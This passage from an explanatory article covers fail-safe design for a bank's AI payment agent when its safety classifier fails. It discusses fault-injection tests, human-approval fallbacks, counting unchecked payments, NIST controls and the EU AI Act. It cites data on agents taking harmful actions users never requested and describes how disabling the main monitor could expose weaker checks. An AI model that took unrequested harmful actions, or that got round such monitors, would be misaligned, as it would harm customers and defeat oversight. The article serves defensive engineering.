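Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the study, but a model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

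The study tested developers reading shell commands, which differ from payments. A customer who sees "Pay £240 to J. Smith, a new payee?" knows whether they hired J. Smith, which the judge doesn't know. But if the bank's customers caught fraud at the study's rate of 13.6%, asking them to approve payments would stop only 31 of the 230 fraudulent payments in the earlier example. The other 199 would cost the bank about £60,000, compared with about £8,600 for blocking everything.

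The wording and frequency of the question probably matter. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflected taste rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. The bank could therefore ask for approval rarely, show the full payee and account number, and make the customer type the amount.

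Trained staff might do better than customers, but an outage creates more work than a small team can handle. If a fifth of the 100 payments a minute go to new payees and each review takes two minutes, the bank needs 40 reviewers. With ten, it could review a quarter of those payments and would have to refuse the rest. Each reviewer would make 50 decisions in 100 minutes, and the testers' attention had dropped sharply by their 50th decision, although a two-minute review is more careful than a click.

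Falling back to human approval can also remove a check without anyone noticing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules cover any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that its classifier can review the commands, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A session that starts in Manual because auto mode is unavailable might therefore run commands that neither a classifier nor a person has checked, and so permit more than auto mode would. An organisation that relies on this fallback should remove the broad rules in advance and test which commands still run without a prompt.

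### Testing with the verdict missing

The simplest way to test these rules is to break the check on purpose, which is called fault injection. The bank should do this in a staging system, a copy of the product with test accounts and no real money. A small program between the gateway and the judge can remove, delay or corrupt each verdict.

| Fault | Variations | Correct result for a payment |
|---|---|---|
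| Verdict removed | Refused connection, server error, refusal for load, expired credential | No payment |
| Verdict delayed | An "allow" just before the deadline, just after it, and ten minutes later | A payment only in the first case |
| Verdict corrupted | Empty reply, cut-off reply, missing field, a score that isn't a number, an "allow" for a different payment | No payment |

The late "allow" needs a separate test because it is a real verdict that arrives after the gateway has refused the payment. A program that processes replies in the background might then send the money, even though the customer has already seen a refusal and may have paid another way.

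The key measure is how many requests get through unchecked, and for payments the target is zero. Testers can measure this with harmless requests, because a harmless payment that goes through without a verdict reveals the same fault as a harmful one.

The bank should count the payments that reach the payment system rather than rely on the gateway's log. Suppose the testers submit 1,000 payments that the judge would allow, and withhold the verdict on 400. The payment system should receive 600. If it receives 612, at least 12 went unchecked, even if the gateway recorded 400 refusals. Matching each payment to its verdict would show which ones went unchecked and whether they share a cause, such as a retry or a late reply.

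A gateway that refused everything would also let no unchecked payments through, so the tests need to measure what still works too. The 600 payments with a verdict should arrive, help pages should load, and card freezes should take effect.

Faults that depend on timing may appear only under load, because two replies that almost never collide in a quiet system may do so when it is busy. Testers should therefore test for them at peak traffic, with random delays. As with the backup's test attacks, 300 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1%, while 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%.

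Other tests should cover the mode itself:

- Stop the judge for five hours, and check that the agent enters restricted mode within seconds and stops after four hours.
- Switch the judge on and off every 20 seconds for an hour. The agent should enter restricted mode once and stay there.
- Restart the gateway during an outage. It should come back in restricted mode, not in normal mode with an empty count of failures.
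- Stop the judge while payments are waiting, then restore it. No payment should leave without a fresh verdict.
- Make one customer's documents time out. Other customers should notice nothing.

A staging system can't reproduce everything. Its credentials may expire on different dates, its quota may be larger, and its documents may be shorter. The bank can also run a drill in the real product by switching staff accounts to restricted mode at a quiet hour. This drill only removes functions, so it is much less risky than cutting off the live judge to see what gets through.

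The bank should repeat the fault tests after every change to the gateway, the judge or the software library that connects them. A library update that changes a retry setting or default value can let through a payment that would previously have been refused, even if the bank's own code hasn't changed.

### Counting unchecked requests in production

In production, the audit field that holds each check's result should also record the mode at the time, the reason for any missing verdict, and an identifier that links the verdict to the payment. Staff can then tell a draft that restricted mode saved as intended from a payment that should not have been sent.

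A single unchecked payment should alert the engineer on duty immediately, because the expected number is zero. For low-risk actions that the bank lets through unchecked by design, an alert on an unusual rate is enough. A third alert should fire if the count stops arriving, because a broken counter can look the same as a month with no unchecked payments. For the same reason, the table of states specifies that the agent stops when the audit log fails.

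Once the judge recovers, it can scan whatever went through unchecked. This helps the bank find victims, suspend accounts and estimate its losses, but scanning can't undo a completed action. The sooner the scan happens, the more harm the bank can still prevent.

Suppose a gateway that fails open lets 4,300 payments through in a 43-minute outage, and the bank can recall a payment within an hour. If the judge can check 150 payments a minute and live traffic uses 100, it can clear the backlog in 86 minutes at the remaining 50 a minute. Working in order of arrival, it would check only the first 1,700 within an hour of the payment. If it instead starts with the 860 payments to new payees, which are the most likely to be fraudulent, it checks all of those within 43 minutes of the payment, while the bank can still recall them. It then gets to the other payments later than it would have in order of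 arrival.

### NIST's controls and the EU AI Act

Three controls in NIST's SP 800-53 correspond closely to this design, though none mentions AI classifiers. They are templates with blanks that each organisation has to fill in.

| Control | What the organisation specifies | The bank's entry | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-24, Fail in Known State | The failures, the state the system fails to, and the information it preserves | With no verdict, the gateway refuses the payment and keeps its details and the reason | No unchecked payments in the fault tests |
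| CP-12, Safe Mode | The conditions that start a safe mode, and its restrictions | Five missing verdicts in 100 start the restricted state | The five-hour outage and rapid-switching tests |
| SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures | Each failure, paired with a procedure | The engineer on duty gets an alert with instructions for that failure | Time from the fault to the correct action in a drill |

A gateway can be unsafe even when its template is complete. An operator could enter "let the request through" under SC-24, because a known state can still be a bad one, and SI-17's discussion includes doing nothing among the possible next steps. An assessor therefore has to confirm that the entries exist and compare them with the safety property.

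A related control, CP-13, covers alternative security mechanisms for when the main one is unavailable. NIST accepts that these may be less effective and suggests reserving them for critical functions because of their cost. The control fits a backup classifier, but it doesn't address an attacker who disables the main mechanism to face the weaker one.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

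An attacker who disables a judge to get a payment through arguably does that. However, Article 15 lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs that make a model err, but not denial of service. It also doesn't require a system to fail closed. An operator could use a degraded mode as part of its case for compliance, but couldn't claim that the law requires one.

The requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. The first group includes AI for credit assessment. An agent that only answers questions and makes payments probably falls outside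 it, but the bank would need to reconsider if the agent also assessed loan applications.

A bank that operates in the EU may find the EU's financial rules more relevant. Open Security Architecture, which maps NIST's controls to other requirements, links CP-12 to Article 11(1) of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. It also links CP-12 to Article 14(4) of the AI Act, on human oversight, rather than to Article 15. Such mappings help an operator find related duties but don't show that implementing a control satisfies the law it is mapped to.

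The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards. Systems that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply. Until then, *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives some idea of the evidence an operator might collect. It lists completed and recorded tests of robustness under difficult or imperfect conditions. A dated report of the fault tests would fit that description, especially if it gave the number of requests that went unchecked during each fault and described any repairs made as a result.
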